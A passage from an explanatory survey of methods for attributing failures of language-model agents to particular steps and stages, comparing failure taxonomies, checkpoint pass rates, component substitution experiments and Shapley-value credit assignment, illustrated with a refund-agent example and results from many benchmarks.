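| First unrecoverable failure (Barke and colleagues) | 2 by the annotation procedure, 7 by the wording |
| Failure becomes inevitable (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 7 |
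| Decisive error, lock-in and first sign (Zhao and colleagues) | 2, then 4 or 7, then 8 |
| Largest loss in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | 4 |

These answers can lead to different repairs. A developer who identifies step 2 as the cause might remove the outdated policy or teach the agent to check dates. One who identifies step 4 might make the agent reconsider its plan when it finds newer information, and one who identifies step 7 might add a check before any irreversible payment.

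Shen and colleagues compared their measurements with judgements by four language models, which had marked the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs. For 66% of the 162 labels, the measured chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. Only seven labels were in the interval containing the largest drop, and 43 came after the point of no return. When a human annotator labelled the mistakes, there was no measured drop at five of the ten steps tested. Many of these comparisons used only 16 restarts on each side of the step, so they could easily have missed a small drop. Even so, a mistake that looks serious in the log often seems to have little effect on the agent's chance of success.

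However, measuring V can miss habitual mistakes, which a developer would especially want to find, because V compares each action with what the same agent would usually do. If the agent always opens the outdated policy, its chance of success is already low before step 2 and hardly changes when it makes the mistake. The method also requires tasks that the agent sometimes passes. Shen and colleagues took their failed runs from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent passed between two and six times in eight attempts. The agent failed another 28 tasks every time, and on those V does not fall.

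### Combined errors and handed-on errors

Steps 2 and 4 jointly caused the refund failure. Correcting either one would probably have prevented the failure, because the agent would have had the current policy before it calculated the refund. Both errors are decisive, and choosing step 2 because it came first is a convention. The later error may be just as important and easier to prevent.

Two errors can also each be enough to cause a failure. Suppose the agent uses the outdated policy and also mistypes the price as $210 at step 6. With the right policy it would still refund $189, and with the right price it would still refund $120. The run fails even if an evaluator corrects one of the errors, so neither error is decisive and the failure has no responsible step. The Who&When definition hides this problem because correcting step 2 also means correcting the later typing error, so step 2 receives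 all the blame.

It is more informative to find the smallest sets of corrections that would make the run succeed. If two errors cause a failure only in combination, correcting either one is enough, so there are two such sets, each containing one error. If either error alone would cause the failure, both must be corrected, so there is one set containing both. Shapley credit, a method from game theory for dividing credit, would assign half to each error in both cases and so would not distinguish them.

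Some runs fail without a single decisive mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls these failures "diffuse" and notes that analyses of first mistakes exclude them. Evaluators who exclude such runs should report how many, since their results apply only to the rest.

In a team, one agent may faithfully carry out another's mistaken instruction. Suppose a support agent reads the outdated policy and tells a payment agent to refund $120. Under the LongRCA rules, the root cause is still the error behind the instruction, even though the payment agent carried it out. The payment agent would be at fault only if it introduced a new error, for example by paying $120 after an instruction to pay $108. In one of the benchmark's software-repair runs, the instruction at step 27 called for a new parser but left out the requirement to connect it to the function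 that needed it. The reference label identifies that instruction as the root cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues would attribute the failure to the payment agent's missed check if that agent was responsible for checking refunds against the policy. Under the LongRCA rules, this attribution is explicitly wrong, because the step that introduced the error remains the cause even when a verifier fails to notice it. A developer may want to fix both the missed check and the original error, but a benchmark that accepts only one of them as the cause will mark the other as wrong.

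### One label or several

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct label. In their example, one analyst thinks a team of agents should have searched the web before writing code. Another thinks starting with code was acceptable, and so finds fault with a different step. Each label follows from a reasonable view of how the agents should have solved the task.

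Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps these differences. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. For each step, they explained the problem and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues then ranked the steps in each run by the share of experts who had marked them. A step that all three marked should be repaired first.

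They also argue that tests with a single correct label understate how well graders perform. They ran six language models three times each on every run, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their measure, nDCG, is higher when the steps marked by the most experts are near the top of the ranking, and its maximum is 1. On runs by Magentic-One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On runs by automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking.

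This evidence is weaker than the argument because it shows that experts disagree, but not that all their answers are valid. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective, so one might have marked the source of an error and another the missed check. Some of the disagreement could disappear if they all used the same definition. The experts could also mark any number of steps, so two who agreed on the main error would still differ if one also marked minor errors. The ranking doesn't show whether a step marked by only one expert is a valid alternative or a mistake. nDCG also gives partial credit, so a grader can score well without being able to pick out the most important step.

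A single label also has practical advantages. Researchers can use it to measure exact step accuracy and compare graders on the same runs. It gives a developer one place to start a repair, although a ranking does too unless several steps tie for first. It lets an evaluator count each failed run once, so the shares of different kinds of failure add up to 100%.

But these advantages depend on a stated definition. A grader that correctly finds the last chance to prevent the refund will name step 7 and score zero if the reference label is step 2. For the same reason, a grader's accuracy on Who&When is not directly comparable with its accuracy on TraceElephant.

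For most diagnoses, the earliest unrepaired error is a sensible main label. It excludes mistakes that the agent corrected, and the evaluator doesn't have to prove that recovery was impossible. The evaluator can separately record missed checks and the last clear opportunity to recover, and flag any run in which several errors together caused the failure.

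## Sorting failures into perception, planning, tool use and other stages

Once evaluators have chosen the step that caused a failure, they still have to decide what kind of error it was. Suppose they choose step 4 of the refund run, where the agent ignores the current policy in its search results. The agent may have overlooked the policy (perception), decided that it needed only the refund instructions (planning), or seen no reason to question the policy it had already read (checking). The log may be consistent with all three. Researchers have developed taxonomies, or sets of defined categories, so that different people label the same failure the same way.

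### How researchers build a taxonomy

Barke and colleagues built the AgentRx taxonomy with grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the data instead of fixing them in advance. Annotators read each run step by step and wrote a short description of every failure, reusing an earlier description when the failures were similar. They periodically merged related descriptions into broader categories. When new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure, they fixed the definitions and relabelled the runs they had already read. The annotators for *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) instead began by agreeing on three phases (planning, execution and writing the response), then settled the finer categories by discussing 104 failed runs.

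The result of sorting depends on which failures researchers collect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failures from academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The papers emphasised planning, reasoning and perception, while the GitHub reports were mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure. Neither collection shows how common each kind of failure is, since programmers are probably more likely to report a broken connection than a poor plan.

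A usable taxonomy needs mutually exclusive categories, a rule for borderline cases, and a statement of the log evidence each category requires. AgentRx includes a checklist of yes/no questions for this purpose. A failed tool call counts as an "invalid invocation" only if the tool reported an error in the request itself, such as a missing argument. If the server did not respond, the label is "system failure". If a website required a login or a CAPTCHA, the label is "guardrails triggered", provided the agent's plan would otherwise have worked. In all three cases, the labeller can cite an error message.

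The checklist is less helpful with questions about what the agent understood. In two of the retail runs, for example, the agent tried to cancel only part of an order, which the shop did not allow. One agent cancelled the whole order when the customer wanted to drop only a garden hose, and the annotators chose "intent–plan misalignment", meaning that the agent misunderstood the goal or its constraints. The other agent used the tool for modifying orders, which rejected the request because it named no replacement item, and the annotators called this an invalid invocation. Both agents seem to have had the same mistaken belief, but they received different labels because they acted on it with different tools.

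### The main taxonomies compared

The best-known failure taxonomy for teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. System-design failures include disobeying the task's specification and repeating steps. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of these modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps a separate context.

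A MAST label records that a behaviour occurred, not that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three models and found incorrect verification in 66% to 94% of failed runs, but also in 14% to 50% of successful ones. An evaluator who wants to know what share of failures each stage caused therefore has to combine MAST with one of the definitions of a responsible step.

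In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) objected that MAST covers only reasoning and coordination. Their taxonomy has three groups. Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool output and a wrong choice of tool. Planning and coordination errors include forgotten context, repeated tool calls and drifting from the goal. System execution errors include missing passwords, rate limits and timeouts, many of which an evaluator would set aside as infrastructure errors. Four annotators with software debugging experience found 841 errors in 575 faulty steps, or about 1.5 per step, so the categories are not mutually exclusive in practice.

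AgentRx has nine categories and assigns one of them to the critical failure in each run. Five describe mistakes by the agent:

- failing to follow the plan or the rules
- inventing information
- making an invalid tool call
- misinterpreting a tool's output
- misunderstanding the user's goal

The other four are an underspecified request, a request that no available tool can carry out, a block by safety rules or access restrictions, and a system failure. Together they account for 38 of the 115 critical failures, or about a third. The agent is still at fault in some of these, because it could have asked for the missing information, but others come from broken tasks. In one, the instructions specified a black lamp but not which of several would be marked correct. The category for blocks also combines an agent's own refusals with CAPTCHAs, so it is unsuitable for analysing safety scores.

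AgentDebug, a framework for diagnosing failed runs, sorts errors into memory, reflection, planning, action and system categories. These are closer to the stages of a single agent's work, with reflection roughly corresponding to checking and action to tool use, but there is no separate category for perception.

| Taxonomy | Basis | Reported agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 150 runs by teams of agents | Cohen's kappa of 0.88 among three people on 15 runs |
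| TRAIL | Earlier research, applied to 148 research and coding runs | "High" on a separate set of 63 runs |
| AgentRx | 115 failed runs in retail, incident response and web or file tasks | No coefficient given |

MAST's kappa is high, but it was measured on 15 runs, which can contain only a few examples of most of the 14 modes. Agreement between the two language models in the computer-use audit was much lower (0.41). The two figures come from different labellers, categories and tasks, so they don't show that MAST is the better taxonomy, but the gap suggests that evaluators should measure agreement again on their own runs.

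Even if labellers agree perfectly within each taxonomy, the stage shares from two taxonomies may not be comparable. In one of the TRAIL runs, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code merely printed the request. The annotators called this a tool selection error, which belongs to the reasoning group. MAST has a mode for mismatches between reasoning and action, but lists it under misalignment between agents, as *LumiMAS* (2025) explains. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), whose three groups are reasoning, control flow and action, classes such mismatches as action failures. Repetition and early stopping cause similar trouble:

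| Behaviour | MAST | TRAIL | *Diagnosing with Insights* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step without progress | System design | Planning and coordination | Control flow |
| Stopping too early | Verification | No separate category | Control flow |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | Misalignment between agents | Reasoning | Action |

A developer who reads that 40% of failures are "planning failures" needs to know which taxonomy produced the figure and how that taxonomy classifies loops.

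### Classifying failures by rule

A program can also assign the categories. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside services. An agent first completed each task on the real services. A language model then turned the successful run into checkpoints that any other successful run should also meet. In a task about share prices, one checkpoint required the agent to retrieve a year of price history with either of two tools. Other checkpoints required a particular value to appear in a tool's output or in the agent's final message.

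The researchers ran 24 models three times on each of 750 tasks, or 54,000 runs, and classified every unmet checkpoint automatically. In 49% of cases a required value was missing, which they call "incomplete aggregation". In 32% the agent never reached a required tool, in 18% it invented an argument, and in 1.5% it called the right tool on the wrong server. These are shares of unmet checkpoints, not failed runs, so a run that missed five checkpoints counts five times.

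The program applies its rules consistently, but the category names describe more than the rules detect. A value may be missing because the agent never looked it up, looked in the wrong place or left it out of the final message. In the share-price task, the message had to contain six terms, including "fundamentals" and "balance sheet", so an agent could apparently miss the checkpoint by using other words. Some categories were also unlikely to appear. Few tasks specified an order of steps, so two categories about order were inactive, and the program had no rule for detecting a wrong branch.

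The checkpoints were also strict. Human reviewers of one model's runs would have passed 230 of the 461 that the program had failed (these figures count reviews, and some runs had more than one). Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that some "incomplete aggregation" reflects this strictness. The 49% therefore describes well which checkpoints agents missed, but it is much weaker evidence that agents are bad at combining information.

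Lin and colleagues designed their rules to separate finding evidence from acting on it. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. For each action a that changes something, the benchmark's designers list a set R(a) of facts that the agent must establish first. The program then applies this definition:

Supported(a) ⇔ the agent established every fact r in R(a) before taking action a

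Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent looks up a different charge, it has not confirmed the amount of the one it is refunding, even if both are $49.99. An agent can therefore issue the correct refund and still fail the case.

In 86 of the cases, the agent only judges a proposed action. In another 175, it should investigate and then do nothing, while 131 require one action and 264 require several. The researchers tested five models, each with two harnesses, and ran every case three times. When the right answer was to do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. When one action was needed and the agent attempted one, it acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs. But when agents gathered all the evidence before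 acting, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness succeeded at least 93.2% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83.3% of the time.

The results separate the stages unusually clearly. For single actions, most agents had much more trouble knowing when they had enough evidence than making the tool call. The success rate after full investigation may be somewhat inflated, because the cases in which agents found all the evidence were probably easier. The finding also does not extend to tasks with several actions, where agents sometimes left the work half finished.

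For those longer tasks, the program records whether the agent lacked evidence at some action and whether it completed only part of the work. With the model GLM-5.2 and the harness ZCode, 80.3% of runs on tasks with a simple sequence of actions lacked evidence and 33.3% were incomplete. These rates add up to more than 100% because one run can have both problems. The researchers also counted runs with both problems separately, so that the shares could be added: 52% of runs lacked evidence only, 5% were incomplete only, 28% had both problems and 2% failed in other ways.

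The harness can change the stage at which a model fails. On single-action tasks, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of cases and took no action in 1% when run with the ZCode harness. With the Inspect harness, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%. The total failure rate was almost the same, at 68% with ZCode and 69% with Inspect. The share of failures at each stage therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as scores do.

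People still have to decide what these rules should require. Two annotators independently reviewed 120 cases, with a kappa of 0.81 on whether each listed fact was necessary and 0.74 on whether the agent or the task had established it. In a separate audit of 300 actions, the program made five errors under the researchers' chosen definition, wrongly accepting three actions as supported and wrongly rejecting two.

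### When the log is not enough

Suppose an agent working from screenshots has to delete invoice 17 but clicks the button beside invoice 18. It may have misread the number (a perception error), concluded that invoice 18 was the one to delete (a planning error), or chosen the right button but produced coordinates a few pixels too low (a tool-use error). The log contains the same screenshot and click in each case.

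The agent's written reasoning can help locate the failure. If it wrote "delete invoice 17" just before the click, the error is probably in the coordinates. But some logs contain no reasoning, and written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the action. The mismatch was visible in the case of the agent that announced a search and then printed the request. An unfaithful explanation is harder to catch when it is plausible, because the labeller sees no contradiction.

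Rules do not remove this problem. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran three agents on them. The agents still took the action in 66 runs, and in 65 of these they had queried the tool that should have returned the record. An agent may have noticed that the record was missing and gone ahead anyway, or it may never have noticed. The log also doesn't establish that the agent queried for that exact record before acting. The researchers therefore describe only what evidence was available to an agent, not what it relied on.

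A label can also suggest that a model lacks an ability it has. *Aegis* (2025) retested models on operations they had got wrong during a run. The models now performed them consistently, so the paper attributes the original errors to distraction by other material in the context. Models also applied a shop's or airline's rules correctly in isolation but had more difficulty when extra information surrounded the rules. An evaluator who saw only the original log might have recommended training the model on a skill it already had.

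Recording what happened separately from why it happened can limit such mistakes. Li and colleagues use two axes, one for the part of the workflow where a failure occurs and one for the capability involved. The wrong click clearly belongs to execution on the workflow axis, but the capability could be perception, planning or precise clicking. If nothing in the log distinguishes them, the accurate label is "unresolved". When labellers have to assign every failure to a stage, the share of failures at each stage partly reflects their guesses.

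Some taxonomies allow several labels for one failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this because causes can interact, and *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does it for its six kinds of planning error. Several labels are appropriate when the log shows several errors, such as a misread price followed by an invalid tool call. If there was only one error and nobody knows its cause, "unresolved" is a better choice than several labels.

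### Separate modules and single models

Some of these ambiguities disappear when an agent consists of separate modules. In a modular version of the invoice agent, one module might list the buttons on the screen, a second choose a button from the list, and a third convert the choice into coordinates. The evaluator can inspect what each module passes to the next. If the list is correct and the second module chooses the button for invoice 17, the error is in the coordinates.

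Kamiński and colleagues used such an interface in one experiment. On 150 tasks, a separate retriever searched a catalogue of 1,168 tools and offered the agent only those that seemed relevant. When it offered eight tools, they included all the tools needed in 48% of tasks. Across settings that offered four to 32 tools, agents made 1,905 attempts at tasks for which a necessary tool was missing, and only one succeeded. The retriever was clearly responsible for a large share of these failures, and we can tell this without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

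The researchers could also separate the retriever's errors from the difficulty of choosing among many tools. The model MiniMax-M3 passed 44% of the tasks when it received the necessary tools and a few others. Its pass rate fell to 24% when the retriever chose eight tools, and to 36% when the model received the whole catalogue. Missing tools therefore lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and a crowded catalogue lowered it by 8.

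Inspecting the interface between modules does not always show which module caused a failure. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, some planners produced plausible steps that the agents carrying them out could not perform. These plans were unrealistic for those agents but might have worked with more capable ones. A developer could reasonably fix either module, so the failure comes from the combination as much as from the planner.

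A single model that reads the screen and outputs a click has no internal list of buttons to inspect. The evaluator can ask the model to name its target before each click and compare the name with the screen. But asking may change how the agent behaves, and a correct name does not prove that the model used it to choose the coordinates.

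## Measuring stages with checkpoints and substituted components

Evaluators can also measure how well an agent handles each stage without diagnosing individual failures or guessing what the agent was thinking. They can count how many runs pass each checkpoint in a series, or replace one stage with a perfect version and measure how much the score rises.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests to return goods. In 900 runs it reads the order and the shop's policy correctly. In 630 of those it chooses the right remedy, and in 504 of those it carries out the remedy without a mistake. Its pass rates are 0.9 for perception, 0.7 for planning and 0.8 for tool use, and its end-to-end score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504.

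### Pass rates at checkpoints

The planning and tool-use rates are conditional, meaning that each one counts only the runs that passed every earlier checkpoint. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ stand for passing the three checkpoints, and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(success) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁ and C₂)

This product rule holds as long as a run succeeds when it passes all three checkpoints and fails otherwise. The stages don't have to be independent.

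The counts also show where runs first fail: 100 at perception, 270 at planning and 126 at tool use. The stage with the lowest success rate doesn't necessarily have the most failures. If tool use had a success rate of 0.6, it would be the lowest of the three, but only 252 runs would fail there, fewer than at planning, because only 630 runs reach tool use.

Hacking challenges suit this method. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) divides each challenge into checkpoints taken from a published solution, such as identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator rights. Each challenge has a single solution path, and the checkpoints follow it in order.

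Other benchmarks impose an order when they score the run. *VAKRA* (2026), which tests agents on questions that need both tool calls and document search, first checks whether the agent retrieved all the required information. It accepts any sequence of calls that does so, and examines the final answer only if the run passes this check. The pass rate for final answers therefore excludes answers based on incomplete information. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, has six yes/no scores for whether the agent opened a relevant source, identified the risk, had evidence for its judgement, reached that judgement in time, intervened, and achieved the result. An agent can intervene without achieving the result, for example when a clinic accepts an inquiry about a pending pickup but doesn't agree to hold it. With harmful requests, the decision to refuse also needs its own checkpoint.

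Checkpoints can reveal changes that the final score misses. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compares runs on a sales-analysis task with and without access to a "skill", a package of task guidance. In two pairs of runs, the agent failed the task both with and without the skill, but its checklist score with the skill was 0.478 higher in one pair and 0.278 lower in the other. Two pairs are too few to establish whether the skill usually helps, but they show that a constant failure rate can hide large effects in both directions.

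### Where the product rule breaks down

An agent can sometimes pass a later checkpoint after missing an earlier one. In an example from *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), an agent has to identify a film and its director, find the director's birth year and then change a playlist. It can change the playlist correctly without finding the year. If evaluators calculate each checkpoint's pass rate over all runs, multiplying the rates may not give the overall success rate. If half the runs pass each of two checkpoints, the success rate is 50% when the same runs pass both and 0% when no run passes both, but the product is 25% in either case.

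Recovery and alternative routes cause the opposite problem, because a run can succeed despite missing a checkpoint. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 runs where the agent misread the order, it notices the mistake later and finishes correctly. The true score rises to 0.524, but the product of the conditional rates is still 0.504. The difference is the share of runs that succeeded without passing every checkpoint. Evaluators should report it, since a large difference means the checkpoints don't describe how the agent succeeds.

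On some tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives credit for earlier checkpoints whenever the final one passes. If the final spreadsheet is correct, the agent gets credit for reading the inputs even when the log lacks the expected keyword. This rule is reasonable when the correct result is hard to produce by accident. On tasks like those in SafeActBench, where agents sometimes issued the correct refund without checking the facts, the rule would hide the skipped check, which is the failure the evaluator wants to find.

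Loops make it harder to define a stage's pass rate, since an agent perceives and plans at every step. An agent that reads each screen correctly 99% of the time reads ten in a row correctly only about 90% of the time. The number of screens also depends on the agent. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), people needed an average of 7.9 steps per task, while two agents took 15.0 and 20.2. Extra steps give an agent more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. It is therefore better to tie a checkpoint to a result, such as having the correct refund amount before sending any money, than to a particular step.

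Even when the product rule holds exactly, conditional rates can mislead because each stage receives a different set of tasks. Suppose the 100 misread returns involved complicated policies. If the agent had read them correctly, it would have chosen the right remedy in only 30% of them and carried it out correctly in half of those. Perfect perception would then add 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 successes, whereas the original rates predict 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56. The planning rate would also fall from 70% to 66% because harder cases would now reach that stage, even though the agent's planning had not changed.

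The same selection effect can distort comparisons between agents. An agent with poor perception may have a high planning rate because only easy tasks reach the planning stage. To compare planning fairly, evaluators can give both agents the correct reading of every page, which is a form of component substitution.

### Replacing one stage at a time

If the returns agent had perfect planning and its other rates stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.504 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a gain of 0.216. Perfect perception alone would add 0.056, and perfect tool use alone would add 0.126. Perfecting planning is therefore the best single repair, though 54 of the 270 runs that first failed at planning would then fail at tool use.

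Engineers used this method on machine-learning pipelines long before language-model agents existed. A program that reads signs in photographs, for example, may have one component that finds the text, another that separates the characters and a third that recognises them. Developers supply the correct output of one component after another and record how much the final accuracy rises each time, which machine-learning courses call ceiling analysis. The gain credited to each component depends on the order in which they are corrected. For the returns agent, working forwards from perception gives gains of 0.056 for perception, 0.240 for planning and 0.200 for tool use. Working backwards from tool use gives 0.100 for perception, 0.270 for planning and 0.126 for tool use, which match the counts of first failures.

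Web and desktop agents often have a similar division. A planner decides what to do, such as "click the red button", and a grounding model finds the button's coordinates on the screen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, swapped these components on 719 tasks, each within a single application:

| Planner | Grounding | Tasks completed within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 9.4% |
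| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.6% |

Better grounding raised GPT-4o's score by 17.3 percentage points, while replacing UI-TARS's planning with GPT-4o's added only 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding was the main bottleneck, but the two replacements were not equally large improvements. In a separate test of grounding, UI-TARS located 64.3% of the described screen elements and GPT-4o located only 2.9%. GPT-4o may have been only a slightly better planner than UI-TARS. The experiment shows that poor grounding severely limited GPT-4o's score, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o planned well.

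*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested planning more directly by giving agents plans based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5-nano completed every part of the plan in 38.5% of tasks and succeeded at 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The plans had about three parts on average, so if the parts were independent and equally hard, GPT-5-nano would have completed each one about 73% of the time and still failed to complete most plans. These figures are approximate because a language model judged success, and it agreed with people on 43 of 50 sampled verdicts.

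The result is good evidence that execution was a major weakness, though some of the plans may not have suited the websites. When the agents wrote their own plans and revised them after exploring a site, the new plans resembled the human ones less but were easier to carry out. Aghzal and colleagues also tried to make execution easier by having the model choose from a list of valid actions instead of describing an action. Invalid actions fell from 34% to 2%, but the model got no better at deciding what to do and tended to pick arbitrary items from the list when it was unsure.

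*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from planning help on desktop tasks. In its agent, Qwen3-VL-32B proposed three actions and chose one, and a specialised grounding model found the coordinates. The agent completed 47.4% of 360 tasks within 50 steps, and 57.4% when given a tutorial for each task. On scientific software, which the model probably knew less well, tutorials raised the score from 18.3% to 40.2%. The agent already had a good grounding model, which may explain why better plans helped it more than they helped the agents in the other two experiments.

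The tutorials mainly helped the agent propose good actions. The desktop score rose by 8.0 points when only the component that proposed actions received the tutorial, and by 0.5 points when only the component that chose among them received it.

Task selection also affected the result. People had verified the tutorials for 110 of the 360 tasks, and a language model wrote the tutorials for the others. The 110 tasks were easier, and tutorials raised the score on them by 4.9 points, from 69.6% to 74.5%, about half the gain on the full set. Tutorials written by a language model worked about as well on the same 110 tasks. An evaluator who used only those tasks would therefore have underestimated how much planning help raised the score on the full set, without getting clearly better plans.

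### When the substitute is not a perfect stage

A supposedly perfect substitute can have faults. *LERa* (2025) gave simulated household robots correct plans and near-perfect execution, yet the robots completed only about 75% of tasks in one environment. The plans did not account for objects hidden in drawers, so a robot sent to fetch a knife might go to an empty drawer. If evaluators don't test the substitute, they may blame its failures on the stages they left unchanged.

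Giving an agent perfect information also doesn't make a stage perfect, because the agent still has to use that information. Nguyen and colleagues tried each action their agent proposed, showed the agent a screenshot of the result, and reset the virtual machine. These previews replaced the agent's own ability to predict outcomes, which only 5 of the 64 benchmarks examined by Chen and colleagues explicitly assess. Looking two steps ahead raised the score from 47.4% to 50.6% without a tutorial, and from 57.4% to 57.7% with one. A language model reviewed 2,116 failures with previews, and the most common problem it found was that the agent misjudged whether the task was complete. The agent may have been unable to use correct predictions, so the small gains don't show that its own predictions were good.

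A substituted component may have information that the original lacked. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a program that planned backwards from the required final actions scored 78.1 on the tool-use benchmark ToolSandbox, compared with 64.4 for a language model in the same role. Both planners received the same planning problem, so this comparison mostly isolates planning. Giving an ordinary agent outside the system the planner's rules about which actions depend on others, as notes, raised its score in one category of tasks, though the rules alone did not explain the full system's advantage there. Evaluators can use this kind of control to separate the effects of better planning and better information.

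The measured gain also depends on the step limit. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) reports that a component for planning and checking completion raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.5 points with a 15-step limit but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 11.3. Each call to the component used steps that Gemini needed for the task.

The mix of tasks can have an even larger effect. In *Alpha* (2026), a scripted planner completed 64% of 75 robot runs and a language model completed 44% of the matching runs. The researchers corrupted the planner's output in 15 of the runs, and the script passed all of these while the language model passed none. On the other 60, both planners passed and failed the same runs. If 30 of the 75 runs had involved corrupted output and the pattern had held, the difference would have been 40 points instead of 20.

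### Dividing the gap with the Shapley value

The returns agent scores 0.496 below perfect, but the gains from perfecting each stage separately add up to only 0.398. The remaining 0.098 comes from runs with faults in more than one stage, which perfecting a single stage would not fix. If the stages are independent, there are 98 such runs in every 1,000.

The Shapley value is a way to divide the whole gap. It is a stage's average gain over every possible order in which a developer could perfect the stages. Let N be the set of n stages and let v(S) be the score when the stages in the set S are perfect. The value of stage i is

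φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain stage i, and |S| is the number of stages in it. With three stages, the weight is 1/3 when stage i comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it comes second. For perception this gives

φ = 0.056/3 + 0.080/6 + 0.070/6 + 0.100/3 = 0.077

The same calculation gives 0.257 for planning and 0.162 for tool use, and the three values add up to 0.496. When the stages are independent, as they are here, a simpler method gives the same numbers. It assigns one unit of blame to each failed run and divides it equally among the faulty stages.

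| Stage | First failures per 1,000 runs | Runs rescued by perfecting this stage alone | Shapley value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 | 56 | 77 |
| Planning | 270 | 216 | 257 |
| Tool use | 126 | 126 | 162 |
| Total | 496 | 398 | 496 |

A developer choosing one repair should use the middle column of numbers, because it predicts what that repair would achieve. The Shapley value is more useful for summarising each stage's contribution to the whole gap. It can also divide credit among the steps of a run, but this requires replaying the run.

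The desktop experiment is a small real example. Tutorials added 10.0 points without previews and 7.1 with them, so the Shapley value of tutorials is 8.55 points. Previews added 3.2 points without tutorials and 0.3 with them, so their Shapley value is 1.75 points. The two values add up to the whole rise from 47.4% to 57.7%. They don't explain why the agent failed the remaining 42.3% of tasks even with both kinds of help.

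*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Its benchmark, CapaBench, starts with a weak model, Llama 3 8B, in every module and tests all 16 ways of replacing modules with a stronger model. On operating-system tasks, replacing all four with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 1.0% to 60.8%. Reasoning accounted for 45.8 points of the gain, planning for 7.8, action for 7.1 and reflection for −0.8. In theorem proving, action accounted for 66.0 of the 79.8 points gained.

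These values depend on the starting model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model, 92% of pairs of tested models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 72% did for planning and 58% for reflection. Chance would give about 50%, so the reflection rankings are hardly informative. High values also don't guarantee that modules will work well together. On shopping tasks, a combination chosen by Shapley value scored 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics, however, the chosen combination scored 83.8%, compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules.

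Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, instead switched five components on and off and tested all 32 combinations. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions that require several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning had one of −0.029. "Planning" here meant an instruction to break the task into subgoals, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a good plan. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70B model's by the same amount. Effects can also change sign between combinations for the same model. A Shapley value averages over these changes, so evaluators should also publish the score for each combination.

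When an agent's modules depend on one another, the effects of removing each one separately can't be added together, because the sum counts their joint contribution more than once. The agent in *WorldGUI* (2025) completed 26.0% of tasks, and removing each of three modules separately lowered that score by 7.5, 6.2 and 16.3 points. These losses total 30.0 points, more than the agent's entire score.

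### States the agent would not reach alone

Critics can object that component substitution tests a different agent. An agent given a perfect plan reaches pages it would not have found by itself, and it may handle them unusually badly or well. The new score then depends on how it handles those pages as well as on the quality of its original plans, so it doesn't measure what share of the original failures planning caused.

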